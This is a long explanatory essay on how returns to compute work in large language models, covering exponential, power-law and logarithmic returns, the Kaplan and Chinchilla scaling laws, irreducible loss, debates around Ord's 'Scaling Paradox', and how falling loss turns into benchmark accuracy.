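# Exponential or sublinear: what more computing power buys in large language models

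## The claim, and the arithmetic of exponential, power-law and logarithmic returns

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. During training, an algorithm runs the model on an enormous collection of writing and code, compares its prediction of each next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve later predictions. ChatGPT and the coding agents that came after it are built on these models. Developers have improved them partly by inventing new methods, but mostly by making everything bigger. The research organisation Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in performance to increases in scale.

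A common summary of scaling is that exponentially more computing power only about doubles a model's accuracy. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a careful argument along these lines in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described much the same curve in *Three Observations*, an essay from early 2025, where he wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant chiefly data and the computing power used to train the model and to run it once finished. Altman drew the opposite conclusion from Ord, seeing the curve as good news because the gains had stayed predictable over many orders of magnitude and more money seemed to keep buying them.

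Statements involving logarithms are easy to misunderstand. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI CEO*, a post to a mailing list, took Altman to mean that a small increase in computing power leads to a big increase in intelligence. Brent Meeker, another member of the list, replied that the logarithm is a sublinear function, which implies that a big increase in computing power leads to a small increase in intelligence. Clark's mistake is understandable, because people use "exponential" both for the cost of progress in AI and for its speed, and the two uses have opposite implications.

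### Compute, loss and accuracy

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the growth in training compute of the earlier GPT models, which is enough to train GPT-2 a million times or to keep an ordinary laptop busy for 30 million years. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run a trained model.

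Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* lists losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the first ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Because text is partly unpredictable, even a perfect predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss. OpenAI does not know how large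 it is for its own data.

Accuracy is the share of test questions, or of steps in a task, that a model gets right. There is no reason to expect it to change in proportion to loss. Loss fell by about a sixth between GPT-4 and the model that did the mathematics, but that does not mean that test scores rose by a sixth.

### How output responds to input

In economics, the returns to an input are the extra output gained by adding more of it while everything else stays the same. Four kinds of returns matter here.

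With linear returns, output grows by the same factor as the input. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor too, though perhaps a smaller one. Output is proportional to C^a, where C is the input and the exponent a determines how fast output grows. An exponent of 1 gives linear returns, and an exponent of ½ gives the square root. With logarithmic returns, multiplying the input by a fixed factor only adds a fixed amount to the output. With exponential returns, adding a fixed amount to the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor. In the table, every relation starts with an output of 1 for an input of 1.

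| Returns | Rule | 10 times the input | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | output doubles with each added unit | 512 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ |
| Linear | output equals input | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.3 | output doubles with each tenfold | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Power law, exponent 0.05 | output grows 12% with each tenfold | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Logarithmic | output gains 1 with each tenfold | 2 | 3 | 4 |

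The exponential in the claim refers to the compute required, and nobody in this debate thinks that compute has exponential returns. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found an exponent of roughly 0.05 for the relation between compute and loss, which is why the table includes a row for it. Loss falls as compute grows, so the entries in that row show how many times smaller it gets.

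All three of the bottom rows are sublinear, meaning that output grows by a smaller factor than input, but not all three need exponentially more input. Under the square root, the required input rises as the square of the output, so ten times the output takes a hundred times the input. That growth is steep but polynomial, like the growth of a square field's area with its width. Under logarithmic returns, the required input grows exponentially. In the table's units, an output of 5 takes an input of 10,000, and an output of 6 takes 100,000. A practical test is to double the output repeatedly. Under a power law, every doubling multiplies the required input by the same factor, whereas under the logarithm in the table, the first doubling (from 1 to 2) multiplies it by 10, the next by 100, and the one after that by 10,000.

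"Exponentially more" is strictly the right phrase if each further point on a test requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor, because those returns are logarithmic. If each doubling of quality requires multiplying compute by some large fixed factor, the returns follow a power law and the phrase is wrong. I would not rely too heavily on this distinction in practice, because a power law with a tiny exponent can give smaller returns than a logarithm. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of the output, which is how Ord gets to about a million times the compute for half the loss. In the table, that power law overtakes the logarithm only after the input has grown by a factor of nearly 10³⁰.

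Altman's version also gives no meaning to "twice as intelligent". Suppose a model took 10²⁴ operations to train. The base-10 logarithm is 24, and doubling it to 48 would take 10⁴⁸ operations. If we count compute in units of 10²⁰ operations instead, the same model scores 4, and doubling that to 8 takes only 10²⁸ operations, although only the unit has changed. A logarithmic scale, like degrees Celsius, has steps of a fixed size but an arbitrary zero, so one can say that two steps were equally large but not that one model is twice as intelligent as another.

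### How output grows over time

None of this settles how fast models improve from year to year, because the input has not stood still. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that training compute doubles every six months. Write growth of that kind as C = e^(gt), where t is time and g is the growth rate. Put it into a power law and the output is

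C^a = (e^(gt))^a = e^(agt),

which is still exponential growth, at the slower rate a times g. Put it into a logarithm and the output is

log C = gt,

which is a straight line: the same amount of improvement every year.

If compute doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the table's three columns correspond to 20 months, 40 months and five years. A quantity that follows the power law with exponent 0.3 doubles every 20 months. Most people would call that exponential progress, although the returns to compute are poor. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling takes ten years. The logarithmic quantity gains one unit every 20 months for as long as compute keeps doubling at this rate.

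Both camps can be right, because diminishing returns to compute are compatible with exponential improvement over time. A chart of such improvement, such as METR's famous chart of how long a task AI can complete, is therefore not evidence that the returns are good. Charts of progress over time and charts of returns to compute also look alike, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a straight line means opposite things depending on which axis is logarithmic. When the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal one shows years, as in the usual picture of Moore's law, a straight line makes exponential growth look slower than it is. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic and shows compute, as in the chart with which OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, a straight line makes logarithmic returns look better than they are.

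This pattern holds only while the input keeps growing exponentially. If compute grew by a fixed amount each year instead, output under the power law would rise ever more slowly, and each new unit of the logarithmic quantity would take ten times as long as the one before. Windows on Theory notes that sustaining exponential growth in inputs gets exponentially harder with time, and lists compute, staff, data and capital as inputs that have all been growing at once. As of late 2025, the essay reported no sign of investment slowing down.

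Altman expects the money to keep coming because of his third observation, that the economic and social value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He offers no measurement of this, but the arithmetic is sound, because an exponential undoes a logarithm. If value only doubles with each unit of intelligence, and each unit requires ten times the compute, then value doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. This is the power law with exponent 0.3 in the table, which is still sublinear. If value rose more than tenfold with each unit, it would grow faster than the compute, and each dollar would buy more than the last. The logarithm alone is therefore little guide to whether scaling pays, which depends on how much value rises with each unit of intelligence.

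### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Diminishing marginal returns mean that each extra unit of input adds less than the one before. They don't imply that progress must be running out, though people often infer this. Under logarithmic returns, the gain from one more unit of compute shrinks in proportion to 1/C, where C is the compute already used, but the total still grows without limit as compute increases. A ceiling on the total is a stronger condition than diminishing returns. Accuracy has such a ceiling because it cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten, whatever its shape lower down.

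Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that, because returns shrink, even companies that scale up exponentially faster than their rivals will end up with little advantage in capability. A year later the same three researchers, with two co-authors, put a condition on that conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They compare a developer whose compute grows by a factor b each year with a poorer one whose compute grows by a smaller factor a, and ask whether the gap in performance closes in the long run. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap always closes, since both developers approach the same limit, one sooner than the other. Under logarithmic returns the gap is t(log b − log a), which widens every year. If performance grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow,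 the gap settles at a constant. Among measures without a ceiling (and with reasonably regular growth), only those that grow more slowly than this let the poorer developer catch up.

This matters because an ability often has several natural measures. Fogelson and colleagues note that in board games such as Hex and Connect Four, researchers have found that a program's Elo rating, the scale that chess players use, rises by a fixed amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of the player's strength, which works like a number of lottery tickets: a player with ten tickets beats a player with one in ten games out of eleven. Suppose a program's strength goes from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 against an opponent who stays at 1. Its rating goes up by 400 points each time, while its share of wins goes from 50% to 91%, 99% and 99.9%. The same improvement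 therefore follows a power law when measured as strength, is logarithmic when measured as rating, and levels off when measured as share of wins. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so the later gains are worthless to someone who only wants to beat humans, though they are exactly what someone trying to beat the best other program needs.

### What "double the accuracy" can mean

A model's accuracy on a test can literally double only if it starts at 50% or lower, because no score can exceed 100%. To describe progress in general, "twice the accuracy" has to mean something else. Two natural candidates are halving the error (the share of questions the model gets wrong) and doubling the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones).

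| Starting accuracy | Accuracy doubled | Error halved | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 55% | 18% |
| 40% | 80% | 70% | 57% |
| 60% | impossible | 80% | 75% |
| 90% | impossible | 95% | 94.7% |
| 99% | impossible | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Doubling the odds is nearly the same as doubling the accuracy when a model scores low on a test, and nearly the same as halving the error when it scores high. The odds can always be doubled again, so this is the least misleading of the three measures across the whole range, though hardly anyone quotes it. Halving the error is a natural measure for high scores but a strange one for low scores, since it turns 10% into 55%.

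Multiple-choice scores can also mislead because they include lucky guesses. With four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average. A model that improves from 30% to 60% doubles its accuracy, but its margin over guessing grows sevenfold, from 5 points to 35.

The literal reading can be close to the claim for scores in the middle of a test's range. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ operations did little better than chance. Beyond that point, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute, which is a logarithmic return. If that trend held, going from 30% to 60% would take about 300 times the compute, and going from 40% to 80% about 2,000 times. The trend cannot hold all the way up, and even in the middle of the range, whether a gain doubles the score depends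 on the starting score. The same 2,000-fold increase that doubles a score of 40% would raise a score of 50% to 90%, which is less than double but arguably more impressive.

Near the top of the accuracy scale, halvings of the error rate are a better guide than percentage points to the compute required. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each halving takes roughly 90 times the training compute, under a simplified model that ignores irreducible loss and treats a right answer as a run of independently correct tokens. Two halvings, from 90% to 97.5% accuracy, would then take about 8,000 times the compute, and a tenfold cut in errors, from 90% to 99%, about three million times. The error in this model follows a power law, so each halving multiplies the compute by the same factor, while accuracy rises by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. How much those last points matter depends on the use. Someone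 who checks every answer by hand will barely notice them, but in a long chain of steps where one mistake spoils the result, halving the error rate allows a chain about twice as long.

An older extrapolation in *Scaling AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates all these readings. A billion-dollar version of a certain model would reach a pass rate of only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. For a thousand times the money, accuracy rises by an eighth, the error rate halves, and the odds of a right answer go from 4:1 to 9:1. Record pass rates had already exceeded both figures by the time CSET published them, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

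## How training compute lowers prediction loss

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a large number of small language models to find out what loss depends on. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. They learned from up to 23 billion tokens of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The results fitted three power laws:

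loss = (N₀/N)^0.076

loss = (D₀/D)^0.095

loss = (C₀/C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute. Each law holds when neither of the other two quantities limits performance. The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so the exponents are more informative. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and doubling the compute lowers it by a little over 3%.

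The researchers calculated C rather than measuring it on the chips. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so C is roughly 6 × N × D. For each compute budget, they found the model size with the lowest loss, corrected for the number of tokens processed at a time, and fitted a line through the results. With both axes logarithmic, the line stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold affected loss only slightly.

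Fits to the same experiments implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. This advice turned out to be wrong, but developers followed it for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla and the irreducible loss

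Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, using over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks and needed much less compute to run.

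"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced its disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the training schedule. The size of each adjustment to a model shrinks on a schedule during training, and the model does best if the schedule ends when the text does. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. This distortion was greatest at small budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it really does. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and loss turned out to curve slightly at larger sizes.

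Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed size on different amounts of text and picked out the lowest loss for each amount of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the bottom of the resulting valley. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. A and B scale the penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Nobody can observe E directly. It is the loss the fitted formula gives as N and D go to infinity, extrapolated from finite models.

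For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Because DeepMind had not released the individual losses, they recovered about 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which implies about 20 tokens per parameter.

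The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text added a further bias of about 13% to the data penalty. The early stop also explains why the original margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The correction changed the numbers in the formula but not the advice to scale model size and training text together.

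### A million times the compute, or a hundred

For a given compute budget, the best split between parameters and text keeps the two penalties in a fixed proportion. Both penalties then shrink at the same rate as compute C grows, and the loss above E falls as C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α + β). The value of κ under each law determines how much more compute is needed to halve the loss above E.

| Law | What it halves | Exponent on compute | Compute needed to halve | Reduction from 10 times the compute |
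|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's team, 2020 | the whole loss | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times | 11% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | loss above E | 0.154 | about 90 times | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | loss above E | 0.178 | about 49 times | 34% |

The first row gives the compute needed to halve the whole loss, while the other two give the compute needed to halve only the reducible part, so the ten-thousand-fold difference doesn't show that Chinchilla made scaling that much more efficient. Under the corrected fit, the Chinchilla model's loss is about 1.97. Of this, 1.82 is irreducible, and more parameters and text can remove only the remaining 0.16. Halving that 0.16 takes 49 times the compute and lowers the total loss to 1.90, a cut of just 4%. For the same increase in compute, the 2020 law predicts a cut of 18%, to about 1.63, which is well below the irreducible floor of 1.82. So for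 a model of this size, the 2020 law predicts a larger improvement from added compute, despite the much higher figure in its row. If that floor is real, no amount of compute can halve Chinchilla's whole loss.

The 2020 law could fit its own data well without a floor because small models' losses are so far above it. The two laws have the same slope where about 28% of the loss is reducible (0.28 × 0.178 = 0.05). In the corrected fit, this occurs at about 10²⁰ operations, which is within the range of the 2020 experiments. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and split it into tokens differently.

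### The Scaling Paradox and the replies to it

Ord's essay for Forethought, *The Scaling Paradox*, describes how quickly resources have to grow to improve accuracy, which Ord defines as one divided by the loss. Compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th, and the amount of text as the 11th. Computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. This steep growth is hard to see in the famous charts because the vertical axis covers a much shorter range than the horizontal one. Ord also points out that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute. In most fields, needing 70 times the resources for a visible improvement would count as a sign of failure.

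The strategy worked anyway, which Ord attributes to how much room there was to spend more. The largest experiments of 2020 cost so little that a company could afford to spend thousands of times more, and the reward, possibly the automation of much human labour, was worth far more than that. On this view, the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by lowering the constant in front of the curve, but they have not changed its shape.

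The loss curve in the Chinchilla paper bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Ord concludes that returns are even worse than a power law, which is right for the total loss. But a power law plus a constant always bends this way, so the bend doesn't show that models are getting worse at learning what remains to be learned.

The most important reply is that loss does not measure usefulness. The independent writer Gwern argued this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) by following a model through its training. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to encode each one. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning spelling and vocabulary lowers it to 3 or 4, though the output is still gibberish. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. If a sentence says Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or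 "she" likes sweet things, any reader notices the wrong pronoun, yet a model that always gets it right beats one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track over several paragraphs of whether someone is dead lowers loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The most valuable abilities may therefore come from the last reductions in loss, which take the most compute. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* makes the same point about the last few tokens that models get wrong.

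This is a good argument against reading a 4% fall in loss as a 4% improvement. But we can't tell from it which ability appears at which loss, as Gwern admits, and some of the remaining loss must come from obscure facts that few users will ever need. The next section covers the empirical question of how loss relates to test scores.

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that new models at three leading companies had disappointed their makers. The economist Scott Sumner took this as a sign of diminishing returns in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*. Gwern replied in the comments that returns had diminished from the beginning and that developers had planned their models around the known rate. A model that did worse than the power law predicted would be news, and Gwern's later note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* proposes reserving the phrase "diminishing returns" for that case.

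The press reports were not enough to show whether the scaling law had broken. A disappointing model would break the law only if its loss was higher than predicted. It might instead have reached the predicted loss but failed to improve on tests, or it might have used only ten times GPT-4's compute, when earlier generations had used around a hundred times as much as their predecessors.

Ord and Gwern disagree less than it seems, because Gwern asks whether models still follow the scaling laws, while Ord asks how useful the improvements predicted by those laws are. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord is neutral on whether the laws will continue to hold, but expects that adding chips to this kind of training will bring fewer practical gains even if the laws hold.

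A participant in the same thread cited OpenAI's charts, which showed its compute and revenue both tripling each year, as possible evidence that value grows fast enough to pay for the compute. Ord doubted that compute was causing the revenue. That would require the two to be almost exactly proportional, which seems unlikely for something as messy as sales, and it is at least as plausible that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford.

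### Why the curve is a power law

Researchers do not agree on why loss follows a power law. One family of theories is based on the geometry of the data. Halving the gaps between points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If a model handles new text by comparing it with similar text it has seen, its error shrinks as the gaps between examples shrink, and the exponent is proportional to 1/d. Text varies in many ways at once, so d is large and the exponent is small. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, credit a version of this idea to Sharma and Kaplan. Kaplan's 2020 team had already suggested that an exponent might be very roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data.

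Another explanation is that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* how this produces a power law. Suppose the frequency of the nth most common skill is proportional to 1/n². The skills beyond the first n then account for a share of all uses proportional to 1/n, so a model has to learn twice as many skills to halve the share it can't yet handle. If frequencies fall only slightly faster than 1/n, as word frequencies roughly do, each doubling reduces that share very little. A frequency proportional to n^(−1.076) would give the 2020 exponent for parameters if every skill takes up the same number of parameters.

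Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills and tentatively found that the frequencies of those skills roughly matched the theory. The theory also explains how abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, because the loss averages over thousands of small jumps. However, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

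Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the exponent for data from text alone. A model can use a word n tokens back only if it has seen enough text to tell a real correlation from a coincidence. Correlations between tokens fade with distance as n^(−b), while the noise in measuring them falls as one over the square root of the amount of text. The usable context therefore grows as the amount of text to the power 1/(2b). As the context length n grows, uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as n^(−g), so the exponent for data should be g/(2b). The researchers measured g and b in a collection of simple stories and a set of Wikipedia articles, and the formula matched the learning curves of small models without any further fitting. The result is impressive, but it covers only the effect of limited text, on two modest datasets.

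Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, reject the premise that the data sets the exponents. They attribute them to the way current models work:

- The step that turns a model's scores into probabilities makes corrections fade as predictions become more certain, so part of the loss falls only as the cube root of training time.
- A model stores more features than it has dimensions, and the interference between them falls in proportion to its width.
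- Its layers average out one another's errors, which gives a penalty that falls in proportion to its depth.

Since the number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, the penalty for limited size also falls as a cube root. Splitting compute evenly between size and text then gives an exponent of 1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. This figure is between those from the two Chinchilla fits, and the formula also describes two other families of models well. But estimates of the data exponent from the Chinchilla runs range from 0.28 to 0.37, so agreement with one third is not a very demanding test.

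If the training text sets the exponent, choosing better text might improve it. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier work in which carefully selecting data produced faster improvement than a power law. If Liu and Gore are right, most improvements to data and design will change only the coefficients, as Ord says algorithmic progress has done so far, and improving the exponent would require a different kind of model.

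Oddly, the laws have also kept holding while chips, number formats and network designs changed. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that the C in the formula stands for "logical compute", the work that a plain version of the model would require, regardless of how machines carry it out. A faster chip or a coarser number format lowers the price of that work but does not change how the loss depends on it. This argument is partly true by definition and does not explain the shape of the curve, but it does show that the diminishing returns show up in spending on hardware and electricity. Unless efficiency keeps doubling, each further step along the curve costs more than the last.

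### Close to the floor

If the corrected Chinchilla fit holds, 49 times the compute would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to 1.90, 2,400 times would lower it to 1.86, and nearly 120,000 times to 1.84. Chinchilla typically assigns the right token a probability of 14%, and under the same fit no amount of compute could raise that above about 16%.

These figures depend heavily on E, which is poorly known. The two fits put it at 1.69 and 1.82, and the difference is nearly as large as Chinchilla's entire remaining room for improvement. E is also specific to the collection of text, the way it is split into tokens and, strictly, the type of model, so a different type of model might reach a lower loss. The form of the equation is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that roughly halves the prediction error within the range of one large set of runs. When the researchers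 fitted both formulas to a sparser selection of those runs and extrapolated far beyond it, the alternative's error was 1.6, compared with 9.8 for the original. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data.

Kaplan's team had no E in their formula but knew that their trend had to level off. If models were scaled as they advised, the amount of training text would grow so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two predictions crossed at about 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of 1.7. The team wondered whether this might be the point where a model had extracted all the reliable information from its text. GPT-4 used about 20 times that much compute and was clearly better than its predecessors. The contradiction came from training models on too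 little text, a mistake that Chinchilla corrected.

They also gave a reason not to judge a model by its total loss. Suppose someone adds a string of random tokens to every passage. The loss goes up, because no model can predict random tokens, but the model is no less able. The relevant measure is the loss's distance from its floor, and a small reduction in that distance could be a large gain in ability. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* describes some evidence for this outside language, from experiments in which generative models, retrained to classify, kept getting better at it even as their original loss approached its floor.

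### When text runs short

If compute grows a million-fold, the Chinchilla rule calls for 1,000 times as much training text, compared with about 40 times under the older advice from 2020. One projection by Hoffmann and colleagues is 26.5 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters and 292 trillion for a model with ten trillion.

If the amount of training text stops growing, the loss cannot fall below E plus the data penalty, however large the model. In the corrected fit, Chinchilla's shortage of parameters and its shortage of text each add about 0.08 to the loss. Making the model ten times larger on the same text would lower the loss by about 0.045, and making it infinitely large would lower it by only 0.08. Once most of that reduction has been achieved, more compute will barely lower the loss unless developers can find more text or get more out of what they have.

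Predictions that text was about to run out have been wrong before. Gwern, commenting on Econlib, recalls that people were already making them between 2020 and 2022, when models had been trained on only a small part of the text that existed. Common Crawl, the standard archive of web pages, left out all of Twitter. Training sets contained a few million books, while Google had scanned perhaps a few hundred million, and newspapers and broadcasters had archives that a rich company could license.

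Gwern also suggests paying graduate students $20 an hour to write, at a rate of a thousand good words an hour. A billion dollars would buy about 70 billion tokens, a twentieth of the amount used to train Chinchilla, so commissioned writing can improve the quality of a training set but cannot make it much larger. Ord still expected in 2026 that a shortage of high-quality text would reduce the share of compute spent on training models to predict text.

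The obvious remedy for a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Chinchilla's training run used Wikipedia 3.4 times, although Hoffmann and colleagues support their rule only for runs that use most of the text once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the formula to runs that repeat text by counting available tokens and processed tokens separately. Liu and Gore are more optimistic. In their theory, loss falls with the number of training steps, and text has seemed to be the limit only because each step normally uses new text. Once a collection is large and varied enough, repeating it should keep lowering the loss. If so, the shortage would limit training less than the Chinchilla formula implies, but every extra step would still require compute, and loss would fall with the same small exponent.

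## How lower loss becomes higher test accuracy

Users notice a model's loss only through what the model can do, which is usually measured by accuracy on a test. Loss can fall for a long time without raising the model's score on a test that is too hard for it, and then a further fall of the same size can add many points. Accuracy therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. The curve is flat at the level of guessing, steep and nearly straight in the middle, and flat again near the top.

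The shape comes from adding up many questions. In one common way of running a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. As models improve, the probability of the right option usually rises, but the model scores zero on the question until that option becomes more probable than every wrong one. Easy questions switch from zero to one earlier than hard ones. If most questions are of medium difficulty, the total score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

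The floor is 25% on a test with four options and about zero on a test where the model writes its own answer. The ceiling can be lower than 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) estimated ceilings of about 90% for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 91% for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible ending to a short description. The same method gave 51% for a set of factual questions, which is probably wrong, because the models' scores were too far below the ceiling to show where the curve levels off.

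### Predicting a score before training the model

The standard method has two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models and used them to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models together took 1% of the compute of the large ones. In the first step, the researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to a "task loss", which measures how badly a model predicts the text of the right answers on a particular test. In the second, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

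accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, b is the lowest accuracy on the curve, and a is the difference between the lowest and highest accuracy. L₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is (k is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises). The predictions were within 2 points on four of the eight tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and amount of text, without first predicting task loss, the average error was more than 30 points.

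Krajewski's team at Apple reached the opposite conclusion about skipping the middle step. They fitted a single formula to accuracy Q and training compute C, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero:

−ln Q = A/C^α

This also gives an S-shaped curve. On five multiple-choice tests, its predictions for larger models were off by about 2% of the score, compared with more than 6% for the two-step method. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better but still predicted worse, because errors in the predicted loss grow when the second step converts loss into accuracy. But the Apple team predicted only up to 6.7 times the compute of the runs they fitted. The larger models in the earlier experiment used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of its largest small model, so these two results don't show which method is better over a long range.

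*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a newer test of the two-step method. The researchers used a separate S-curve to predict the score on each of 17 tests, then averaged the predictions and converted the average into a score on a standard set of 22 tests. The forecast was 0.3837, very close to the model's actual score of 0.3865.

Such averages can hide erratic results on individual tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that accuracy improved predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, accuracy was noisy, had no trend, jumped, rose and then fell, or got worse as the models improved. Small details of the setup mattered. On a test of common sense, accuracy went up and down in one group's experiments but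 followed a clean curve in another's, which used a different number of answer choices. One test seemed to have no trend until researchers looked at models with a wider range of losses, so the 39% partly reflects how people run these studies.

Accuracy is harder to predict than loss partly because it also depends on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* by following individual questions across five families of models. On a typical test, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer with the other available options, the correlation was that strong for only about 40%, and scoring each answer as simply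 right or wrong weakened it further. For example, a model might raise the probability of the right option from 10% to 20% while raising that of a wrong option from 5% to 25%. Its loss on the right answer would improve, but it would now get the question wrong.

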